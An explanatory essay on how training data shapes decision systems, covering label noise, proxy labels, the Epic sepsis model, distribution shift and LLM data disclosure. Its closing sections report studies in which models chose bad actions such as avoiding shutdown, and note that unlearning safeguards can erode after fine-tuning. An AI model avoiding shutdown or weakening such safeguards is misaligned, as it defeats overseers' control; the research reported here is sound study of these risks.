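At the clinic's threshold of 0.05 the damage looks milder. The system starts to refer at a true probability of 0.071, as if a dangerous renewal were 13 times as bad as a needless referral, rather than the 19 times the clinic chose. But this depends on the mistakes being spread evenly. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests should go to a doctor, and 40 of those 100 are for a blood thinner. If the 30 mislabelled requests, only 3 per cent of the total, are all among those 40, the scores for the blood thinner will be about a quarter of what they should be. The system will then renew it whenever the true probability is below 0.2, four times the level the clinic intended, while handling every other drug correctly.

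More data does not help. With ten million requests the program would estimate 0.7p very precisely, and a held-out test from the same records would contain the same mistakes. If the clinic knew about the 30 per cent, it could divide the scores by 0.7, but it cannot work out that figure from the labels. If 7 per cent of requests are labelled "refer", perhaps 7 per cent needed a doctor and the records are perfect, or perhaps 10 per cent did and the software lost three in ten. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that in most problems with noisy labels, the data do not determine the best rule when nobody knows how the mistakes are distributed. Exceptions include some problems in which the two answers are equally common, but referrals at the clinic are much rarer than renewals.

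The pharmacist who checks the requests against the patients' notes could catch this only if the doctors wrote down their telephone calls. If they did, she would find about ten wrong labels in every 300 marked "renew" and would probably notice the pattern. If they did not, neither she nor a second pharmacist would find anything, so comparing their labels would not help. Anyone who had used the old software, however, could have explained the problem in a minute. The pharmacist would also miss errors caused by a mistaken belief about which drugs are safe together, if she shared that belief with the doctors.

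### Correct labels for the wrong quantity

The software at the clinic was arguably not wrong, since the doctors did renew those prescriptions. The engineers had used a proxy label, which recorded what happened to the prescription, to stand for whether the patient had needed a doctor. The best-known study of a proxy label is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). Many American health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs for programs that provide extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, software of this kind scores about 200 million people a year.

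The researchers obtained one widely used tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if they scored at or above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function than White patients with the same score.

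The tool used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict what each patient would cost the following year. It predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, for example, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to barriers to care such as transport and work, to how doctors treat Black patients, and to how much those patients trust doctors. An accurate prediction of cost would therefore understate how ill Black patients were.

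To find out how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new predictors that differed only in what they predicted. They then looked at the patients each one placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
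| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three predictors are defensible and perform similarly on the usual measures, but one selects almost twice as many Black patients as another. The tool's manufacturer repeated the main analysis on its own data on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score fell by 84 per cent, from 48,772 to 7,758.

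The researchers estimate that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They simulated this by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The estimate measures the size of the gap, but a new label would not necessarily close it, since even the model that predicted chronic conditions reached only 26.7 per cent. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. People who see doctors less often probably have more undiagnosed illnesses, and the program is meant for the patients who would benefit most, who are not necessarily the sickest.

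Checking every cost against the bills would not have exposed any of this, because the costs were right. The researchers found it by linking the scores to diagnoses and laboratory results and comparing the two groups, which required them to know patients' race. They also needed a reason to look, and one was available. By their account, researchers had known for at least two decades that health systems spend less on Black patients with the same needs. The duty in Article 10 to state what the data is supposed to measure might have helped if someone who knew that literature had read the statement "cost measures need".

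The wording of a question can also change what a label measures. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple codes, for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features. The dress code, for instance, ruled out short shorts and short skirts (Scientific American, *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*). For each code, people recruited online labeled 2,000 images or snippets of text, with 20 people labeling each item in each of two conditions. In the descriptive condition, people ticked which features were present without seeing the code, and the researchers counted a person's answer as a violation if it included any of the features. In the normative condition, people read the code, judged whether the item broke it and then gave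 their reasons.

The descriptive procedure produced more violations under every code, though logically the two procedures should agree. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. For meals, 37.8 per cent of the items received significantly different labels in the two conditions. Telling the describers the setting, such as an office or a school, did not remove the difference. People seem to give the benefit of the doubt when they know that somebody may be in trouble. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that their participants thought a false accusation worse than a missed violation when judging, but weighed the two errors equally when describing.

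If so, labels that record judgements already reflect a view of how serious each kind of error is. The clinic's labels probably do too, because a doctor who refers when in doubt is applying her own threshold. When the clinic then sets its threshold at 0.05, it may be counting some of that caution twice.

The difference also appeared in trained systems. Those trained on descriptive labels agreed less often with people's judgements on held-out items and wrongly flagged violations more often. In the researchers' tests, switching from normative to descriptive labels reduced accuracy about as much as replacing 20 to 40 per cent of the normative labels with noise, or discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the data. On the forum comments, using normative instead of descriptive labels improved accuracy by 5.5 per cent, while moving to a much larger model improved it by 2.1 per cent.

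These results assume that the normative labels are correct, since the researchers scored every system against them. They defend this choice by arguing that such a system is meant to reproduce human judgements, but they leave open whether people should settle the facts first and then apply the rule. Someone who thinks rules should apply strictly could prefer the harsher system. The codes were fictional, and the labellers came from a single online marketplace. Balagopalan and colleagues also found no public example of a system that decides violations from factual labels alone, though they strongly suspect that the practice is standard. The experiment does establish that two data sets with the same items and the same written rule can produce systems of different severity. An inspector comparing the labels with the pictures could defend nearly all the labels in either set, because the disagreements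 are mostly about borderline cases. She would need to see the question the labellers answered to know which set she had.

Even a label that records exactly the outcome people care about can mislead. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the network for one data set assigned the higher risk to the patient who died 86 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for logistic regression. But another method, which produced readable rules, had learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

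According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the team raised this with the doctors at their next meeting, and the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their risk below the average. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek help sooner. If a hospital had used the prediction to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would have lost the intensive care that lowered their risk.

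The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have repaired that fault, but they could not read the networks to find others. For example, pregnant women might also have looked safe because they received aggressive treatment. The team chose logistic regression, which let them see and change the weight for asthma. Some twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to one of the original data sets, with 14,199 patients, and it was at least as accurate as the other methods they tried. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also assigned lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease and to those with a history of chest pain. The original project had not noticed these two patterns, which the researchers suspect have the same cause.

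The data accurately recorded who died. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers. The labels recorded what happened to patients who received the usual care, which is what an insurer wants to predict. But the hospital needed to know what would happen to patients without that care. The renewal clinic would have the same problem if it trained its system on an outcome, such as whether the patient went to hospital within a month, instead of on its doctors' decisions. If its doctors had watched patients on blood thinners closely and kept them well, the system could learn that blood thinners are safe to renew without a doctor.

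### Whether these are faults in the data

Someone who regards training data as the main safeguard can reply that every one of these examples supports their view, because the systems failed because of their labels and better labels would have made them safer. Obermeyer and colleagues similarly conclude that biases from the choice of label "are fixable", and that the way to fix them is to change the data rather than the statistical technique.

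This is correct as a claim about how much data matters, but the argument for inspection also depends on people being able to tell good examples from bad ones before the system harms anyone. Inspectors can often find bad records if "bad" means false, but the cost data and the pneumonia data were good by that standard. Both were bad if "bad" means unsuited to the decision, but nobody can establish that from the records alone. Defining good data as whatever leads to good decisions would make the second step of the argument true by definition, and inspecting the data would then mean finding out whether the system decides well.

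Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, point out that many different causal stories can produce the same data set, so it is generally impossible to tell from the data which one is right. For example, a table with columns only for asthma and death can't show whether asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia or doctors protect people with asthma. Kusner and Loftus recommend experiments and expert knowledge to settle such questions, but experiments are not always possible. Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to vary patients' care just to collect better training data.

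Reading the records is still worthwhile. In the pneumonia data, 91 per cent of the patients had a heart rate of zero. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, and Caruana and colleagues inferred that staff had entered zero for every rate they considered normal. They noticed the problem from the shape of a curve in the readable model, but an inspector going through the rows would have seen it within minutes. She could not have seen from the rows that people with asthma were being sent to intensive care. A short list of learned rules was more useful for finding that fault than thousands of accurate records, which counts against the idea that data is always easier to check than a system.

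Some of the missing knowledge could be recorded with the data. Balagopalan and colleagues propose that anyone who produces a data set should disclose the exact question they asked the labellers and state which decisions the labels suit. This would take very little effort, and it would have been enough to tell their two sets of labels apart. It would have helped less with the cost data, because everyone involved knew what the label was and still thought it reasonable. At the clinic, the pharmacist would benefit from spending part of her month away from the records, asking the doctors and whoever ran the old software what had to happen before a request was marked "renew".

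## When the examples leave out the cases that matter

Suppose the pharmacist has finished, and all 10,000 requests now have the right answer to the right question. They may still not include the examples the program needs. Some kinds of patient may appear too rarely for the program to learn much about them. Some outcomes may be missing because an earlier decision prevented them. Next year's patients may also differ from the ones in the records.

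### Patients who are scarce in the data

If one drug accounts for half a per cent of the clinic's requests, the records contain 50 examples of it. A system that got all 50 wrong would lose only half a percentage point of accuracy. The engineers would have trouble noticing, because a test on a held-out fifth of the records would include only about ten requests for the drug. Even if the system got all ten right, its true error rate on that drug could be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If it got 50 out of 50 right, that upper limit would fall to 6 per cent.

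Much larger groups can also be scarce in training data. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, varied the share of women in sets of chest X-rays and measured the effect on neural networks trained to detect disease. Their main source was a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 conditions such as pneumonia and hernia. They built training sets with only men, only women, or 25, 50 or 75 per cent women. The male and female sets had the same number of cases of each disease, so sex was the main difference between them. They repeated the experiment 20 times with new random selections, and confirmed the results with two other network designs and a second collection of X-rays.

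The researchers scored the networks by AUC (area under the curve), the measure used in the pneumonia study. It is how often a system ranks a patient with the disease above one without it, and random guessing scores 0.5. Networks trained only on men did consistently worse on women, and networks trained only on women did consistently worse on men. Even when a quarter of the training images came from the scarcer sex, average performance for that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced set. Networks trained on a balanced set did about as well on each sex as networks trained only on that sex, with no significant difference. Balance may still lower performance for the majority sex, but any drop was too small to detect in 20 repetitions.

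This experiment shows that a data set can be representative without containing enough examples from every group. If three-quarters of a hospital's patients are men, a model trained on data with the same proportions will probably work less well for women than one trained on equal numbers of men and women. Article 10 requires data to be "sufficiently representative", which a provider could read as a requirement to match the hospital's proportions.

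An inspector also needs to know who is in the data. Larrazabal and colleagues found that most public collections of medical images did not record patients' sex, and that the relevant American guidance on approving diagnostic software did not list sex among the characteristics developers should describe. The inspector can't safely guess which group will do worse, so somebody has to measure performance for each one. Medical researchers have long studied mostly men, which might suggest that diagnostic software would do worse for women, but *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* (2023) reports the opposite.

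When real cases are scarce, developers can make up the missing ones. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, was trained partly on constructed cases that doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York helped to write. Constructed cases can cover rare cancers and can be free of gaps and clerical errors. But they include only the complications that their writers thought of, and the answers reflect the preferences of the writers' hospital. A patient elsewhere may have three other illnesses or no access to the preferred drug.

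### Outcomes that nobody could observe

When a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody finds out what that person would have done if released. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which cases have a label.

Suppose 200 defendants look identical in the records, but the judge can see that 100 of them have come to court with family who will keep an eye on them. He releases those 100, and 10 of them commit a crime. He jails the other 100, 40 of whom would have committed a crime if released. A program trained on the records of the released defendants would estimate the risk for everybody in this group at 10 per cent, but the true figure is 25. The estimate is wrong even though every label is correct, and more cases from the same judge would not fix it.

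The best-known attempt to deal with this is a 2018 study of bail decisions in New York City by a group of economists and computer scientists. Courts there assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80 (these figures are also invented). The researchers can start with the lenient judges' 90, whose later behaviour is on record, and remove the ten that the algorithm ranks as riskiest, as if they had been jailed. This leaves 80, the same number that the strict judges released, so the researchers can compare the crimes in the two groups without guessing what any jailed defendant would have done.

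This comparison can show whether the algorithm is better than strict judges at choosing whom else to jail, but not what would happen if it released somebody whom even the lenient judges had jailed. For their headline estimates, the researchers therefore also had to infer how jailed defendants would have behaved from the behaviour of released defendants with similar records. That inference could be wrong if the judges had responded to something missing from the records, such as the presence of a defendant's family in the courtroom.

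In one simulation, using the algorithm's predictions reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent with no change in the share of defendants jailed, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities. The headline figures count failing to return to court as a crime, because that was the risk judges had to consider under New York law. Judges may also have had aims beyond the outcome the algorithm predicted, and if so, comparing them on that outcome alone makes them look worse than they were.

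Even with those caveats, this is fairly strong evidence that a system trained on incomplete data can improve on the people who produced the data. But the evidence came from a feature of the courts that nobody designed for this purpose, and an inspector would not have found it by reading the case files. The renewal clinic has no missing labels as long as it trains on doctors' decisions and not on hospital admissions.

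### A population that differs from the records

The error bound for a finite set of rules assumed that the examples came from the population that the system would serve. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what happens without that assumption. Leaving aside an allowance for sampling luck, their result is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

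Here h is the trained rule, ε_S(h) is its error rate in the population that supplied the examples, and ε_T(h) is its error rate in the population where people use it. The quantity d measures how far apart the two populations are. Two candidate rules may disagree with each other more often in one population than in the other, and ½d is the largest such difference in frequency for any pair of rules. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of the two error rates that any single candidate rule can achieve.

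The proof compares h with the best single rule, h*. In the new population, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree there at most ½d more often than in the old population, where they disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

Engineers can estimate the distance without any labels. They mix equal numbers of old and new requests and train a program to tell which is which. If the best such program is wrong about a share e of them, ½d is roughly 1 − 2e. A program that can only guess implies no distance, while one that is wrong 40 per cent of the time already adds 20 percentage points to the bound. (Strictly, the program must look for the patterns on which two candidate rules could disagree.)

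The allowance for sampling luck is much larger. For the clinic's million or so rules, with 10,000 requests from each population, it is about 80 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take about 125 million requests from each population, so nobody could certify a clinic's system this way. However, the allowance is an upper limit, and the actual loss may be far smaller.

The bound is more useful for distinguishing two kinds of change. If the clinic starts serving a nursing home, the requests themselves look different, so the distance grows and the engineers can detect it. If a new guideline reverses the right answer for 8 per cent of requests, the requests look the same as before and the distance is zero. But any single rule must be wrong about those requests either before or after the change, so λ is at least 8 percentage points. The engineers need new labels to discover this.

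A population can also change in a way that leaves a system's error rates alone but makes its alerts much less useful. Take a system with 90 per cent sensitivity, which means that it flags 90 per cent of the people who have a condition, and 90 per cent specificity, which means that it clears 90 per cent of those who do not. Among 1,000 patients, it produces these alerts:

| How common the condition is | Patients who have it | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
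|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in five | 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| One in fifty | 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |

The system is right about 900 of the 1,000 patients in both rows. But a doctor who learned to take its alerts seriously in the first setting would waste most of her effort in the second, and would probably start to ignore them.

The scores need adjusting too. A score of 0.5 that was accurate when one patient in five had the condition should be about 0.075 when one in fifty does. The correction multiplies the score's odds by the ratio of the condition's new odds to its old odds, here (1/49) ÷ (1/4). It requires knowing the new frequency, and it assumes that patients with the condition look the same as before and that patients without it do too. Engineers who add rare cases to a training set to make up for scarcity create the same mismatch and have to correct the scores for it.

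### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released a model that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Karandeep Singh and his colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had reported an AUC of 76 to 83 per cent, but the team measured 63 per cent.

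Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model issued alerts in 6,971 stays, nearly one in five, but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to check eight flagged patients to find one case. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, the group an alert could have helped most.

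Singh explained this case mostly by its labels, although people often cite it as an example of distribution shift. Epic had identified sepsis from hospital bills, which staff fill in differently between hospitals. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict what clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan team left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, given its definitions.

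The variation between hospitals is better evidence that the population matters. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the original model's AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, which is good. But some of that range may come from how the researchers counted cases, since *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) notes that the definition of a case and how common sepsis is both strongly affect such measurements.

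Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes it as trained locally, on a clinical definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own past patients. To compare the four systems, they set the threshold at each so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

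| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold (scores run from 0 to 100) | Specificity | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. The old model's AUC on the same visits ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The study doesn't isolate how much of the improvement came from local tuning, because every site tuned the model and Epic also changed the labels and the method. Still, the four thresholds show the risk of skipping local checks. At a threshold of 14, Michigan missed 40 per cent of sepsis, and it would have missed more at Emory's threshold of 37.

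The table also shows the effect of sepsis frequency. MetroHealth's false-alarm rate was a third of Oregon's (4 per cent against 12), but a smaller share of its alerts were correct because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

These figures omit some of the patients who most needed help. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, because those scores are unreliable. At Michigan, 30 per cent of patients with sepsis already met the definition of sepsis by then, and Wong and colleagues had to exclude them. A hospital that relied on the model alone would have had no usable warning for these patients.

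Some hospitals kept the old model despite better evidence. Epic told the researchers that, as of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### Decisions that change the next data set

Retraining can cause the feedback loops that the EU's legislators warned about. If the patrollers in the Indian wildlife project had gone only where the model predicted poaching, they would have recorded it only there. Engineers who retrained the model on those records would have seen its first predictions confirmed.

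At the sepsis sites, this feedback could make the alerts look either more or less accurate than they were. Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected when clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, which would help the alert count as correct. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's measured accuracy. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, and they thought a large effect less likely because the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old model. But if an alert leads to early antibiotics that prevent organ failure, the patient never meets the definition of sepsis and the alert looks false. Engineers who retrained on such records could teach the model that these patients are safe, as the pneumonia project nearly did with asthma.

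A clinic that leaves every decision to the system could get worse results with each retraining. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 requests should go to a doctor, and the first system, trained on doctors' decisions, refers 80 of them. Nobody checks the other 20, so they are recorded as "renew". Engineers train a second system on those records, and it too catches four-fifths of the requests marked "refer", or 64. A third catches 51. Each time, a test on held-out cases from the latest records would show the system catching 80 per cent of the requests marked "refer", even though the third system misses nearly half of the patients who need a doctor.

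### What monitoring and retraining require

Most engineers would watch for changes in the cases a system handles and retrain it on recent ones. Someone who trusts good data can reasonably say that this keeps the examples representative of current cases. There is some evidence that such repairs work. *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson, 2026) reviews 27 studies of AI in vehicles, machinery and similar equipment. In one, a simulation of a system that monitors hydraulic equipment, gradually worsening sensors reduced the share of problems it caught from 91.1 to 78.3 per cent. Removing the influence of the bad data from the trained model recovered much of the loss. But the researcher could know the simulated equipment's true condition throughout, whereas a clinic can rarely be as sure of its patients' true conditions.

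Retraining does not require throwing away the old cases. Ben-David and colleagues also studied how to combine many old examples with a few new ones. The engineers choose a weight α between 0 and 1 and look for the rule with the smallest value of

α × (error on new cases) + (1 − α) × (error on old cases)

The possible harm from the mismatch is then at most (1 − α)(½d + λ), so it shrinks as the new cases count for more. But a small sample of new cases is noisy, so the best weight depends on the number of old and new examples and on how much the two populations differ. In experiments on classifying opinions in text, Ben-David and colleagues found that intermediate weights did better than using only the old cases, using only the new ones, or counting every example equally. The clinic can't use this method without some labels for new cases.

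Monitoring the incoming requests takes little effort, but it would reveal only the nursing home, not the new guideline. The system's confidence is a poor substitute for labels, since Gopinath and colleagues report that neural networks may remain confident about inputs unlike anything they were trained on. They also point out that a monitor usually compares new data with the training data, so a fault already in the training data looks normal. Methods for monitoring during use were the largest group in the 27 studies, but researchers had rarely connected them to checks on where the training data came from, and no study covered the whole path from collection to use.

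Monitoring for errors also takes many labels. Suppose the clinic's dangerous renewals double, from 5 per 1,000 to 10 per 1,000, and doctors review a random 200 renewals a month. They would expect to find one dangerous renewal in a normal month and two after the change, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They would need to review roughly 2,000 renewals, which would take ten months, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard. Detecting the same change for a single blood thinner would take about 2,000 renewals of that drug alone.

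The reviewers must also be able to disagree with the system. A doctor who sees "renew" on the screen before she judges the request may go along with it, and her label then adds little to the system's decision. Running an old and a new system side by side, with neither affecting patients, would avoid some of this influence. Wong and colleagues considered that the ideal design, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care and could not switch them off.

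The clinic could send a random few per cent of requests to doctors who cannot see the system's answer. This would take some of their time and make some patients wait, but it would provide independent labels for every kind of request, including those the system would have renewed. A court has no comparably safe option, because it can only keep learning about defendants an algorithm rates as dangerous by releasing some of them. The bail researchers avoided this problem because lenient judges had already released people whom strict judges would have jailed. If one algorithm decided every case with the same threshold, this variation between judges would disappear, and later researchers could not repeat the comparison.

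## Decision systems built on language models whose data cannot be fully inspected

So far the clinic's system has learned only from 10,000 past requests, which one pharmacist can read in a month. Many newer systems are built on a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast collection of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Doctronic, the company behind one of Utah's renewal pilots, uses several such models. Because it has learned from text that nobody at the clinic has read, a large language model can take in a patient's message or a doctor's free-text note and give a plausible answer about a renewal before anyone has shown it any of the clinic's records.

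### What the model learned from

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, a program cuts documents into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The program then adjusts the weights to reduce the average of

−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

over the whole collection, where xₜ is the token that actually came next. The penalty is small if the model gave that token a high probability and large if it gave it a low one.

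Nobody has to label the training text, because the next token serves as the label. In a sense these labels are never wrong. If someone wrote on a forum that two drugs are safe together when they are not, "safe" is still the correct label because it is the word that came next. A bound on the model's error would therefore limit its mistakes in predicting the next word of a web page, but it would not limit its mistakes about renewals.

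A pretrained model continues text and may not answer a question, so developers fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Some are sample conversations to imitate, and others are pairs of answers with the better one marked. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) gives the amounts of data for a research model with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by commercial standards. The last column assumes three-quarters of a word per token, 250 words a minute, one minute for each conversation or pair, and the pharmacist's working month.

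| Stage | Material | Amount | Time for one person to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | General web text | 500 billion tokens | 12,500 years |
| Midtraining | Longer and better documents, some practice questions | 50 billion tokens | 1,250 years |
| Fine-tuning on conversations | Sample answers to imitate | 2.15 million conversations | 18 years |
| Fine-tuning on preferences | Pairs of answers | 270,000 pairs | 2 years |

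Even the small, curated sets are too large for one person to read carefully. The developer can search all of this material by computer, but the clinic usually has none of it, and a software company in between may have fine-tuned the model again. If the clinic then does a last round of fine-tuning on its own 10,000 requests, the pharmacist's month of checking is still useful, but it covers a tiny part of what the model learned from.

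### What developers disclose

The EU's AI Act requires companies that put a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of the content they trained it on. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. In the European Commission's template, companies list the main data sets, the types of source, and the websites they scraped the most text from. Legislators wanted the summary to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest enforce their rights, and a list of sources does this quite well. A clinic could learn from it that the developer had scraped a particular health forum, but not what people had written there about blood thinners.

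The Act also requires most developers to give companies that build systems on their models documentation that covers where the data came from and how the developer selected it. A clinic that buys the finished product is not entitled to that documentation. Article 10 makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for the system's data, but it does not set out how a provider can vouch for text that only the model's developer holds.

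Voluntary disclosure varies widely by company and topic. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they reveal about their flagship models. Twenty of its indicators cover how a company acquired its data, how it processed that data, and what the resulting data contains. The average score was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the topics on which companies revealed least.

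The drop from 58 somewhat exaggerates the change, since the researchers had rewritten many indicators and added companies they had not scored before. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, published its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies that release open models also do not necessarily disclose their data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let anyone download the weights of their flagship models, yet their scores averaged 30.

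Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. This undermines the held-out test, which was the alternative for large networks, where the bound fails. If a medical exam's questions and answers were on the web, a model may have seen them in pretraining, and its score would partly measure memorization. A buyer who cannot see the data can't rule that out, though the clinic could avoid the problem by testing the model on the clinic's own unpublished records.

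### Choosing the text changes the model

This secrecy matters because experiments show that the choice of training text can make a large difference. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied whether developers can keep a model ignorant of a dangerous subject, in this case biological knowledge that could be relevant to weapons, by leaving it out of the training text. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens.

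The filter first used a list of keywords to pick out suspicious documents. The stricter version discarded all of them, which removed 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents. In the milder version, a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, checked the suspicious documents from the last 50 billion tokens and put back those it classified as harmless. This reduced the share discarded at that stage from 9.4 to 5.0 per cent. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

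It was difficult to measure whether the models lacked this knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer on the standard multiple-choice test scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 for blind guessing. The researchers removed every question that three other models could guess from the options alone, and they also tested the models without showing them the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that second test and showed no apparent loss of general knowledge.

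The filtered models also resisted relearning the forbidden subject through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about it, more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood. Those methods let a model learn the subject during pretraining and suppress the knowledge afterwards. One of them quickly stopped working after ordinary fine-tuning on text unrelated to biology. A software company that buys a model and fine-tunes it on prescriptions could therefore weaken such a safeguard without meaning to or noticing.

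Filtering controls what a model knows, but its answers also depend on the text supplied with each request. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it. The clinic's system would similarly depend on text such as a patient's letter or a page from a drug database, which no inspection of training data covers. The researchers also added deliberately false documents on the subject, expecting them to reduce the models' knowledge further, but the documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps by making them better at guessing. Several commercial developers say that they filter their pretraining data too, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

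Tice and colleagues tested whether training text affects how a model behaves as well as what it knows. Web text contains many descriptions of artificial intelligence, from novels about murderous computers to research on how models might deceive their developers. A model that learns to predict such text might learn to predict that an AI system will behave badly, and then answer as such a system would when a user addresses it as an AI.

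The researchers trained four models that differed only in their training text about AI. One had ordinary web text and another had most discussion of AI removed. The other two had ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of extra documents, which showed AI systems choosing badly for one model and well for the other. Six other language models wrote these documents, nearly 15 million in all. The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. The bad action was always tempting, for instance because it let the system avoid being shut down. The extra documents described situations similar to 2,671 of the scenarios, but none matched the other 1,503.

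| Text about AI | Bad choices, scenarios with matching documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents, AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents, AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The researchers presented the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first one would score 50 per cent. The scores of 45 and 51 per cent are close to that, and the extra bad examples had no effect on scenarios without matching documents. The fall to 9 and 6 per cent is a much stronger result, and it carried over to new scenarios. However, the same language model wrote all the scenarios, and picking one of two printed options is quite different from acting.

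The difference persisted after all four models had gone through identical fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained with good examples. Adding the good examples only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit. General ability fell by at most 4 percentage points across seven tests.

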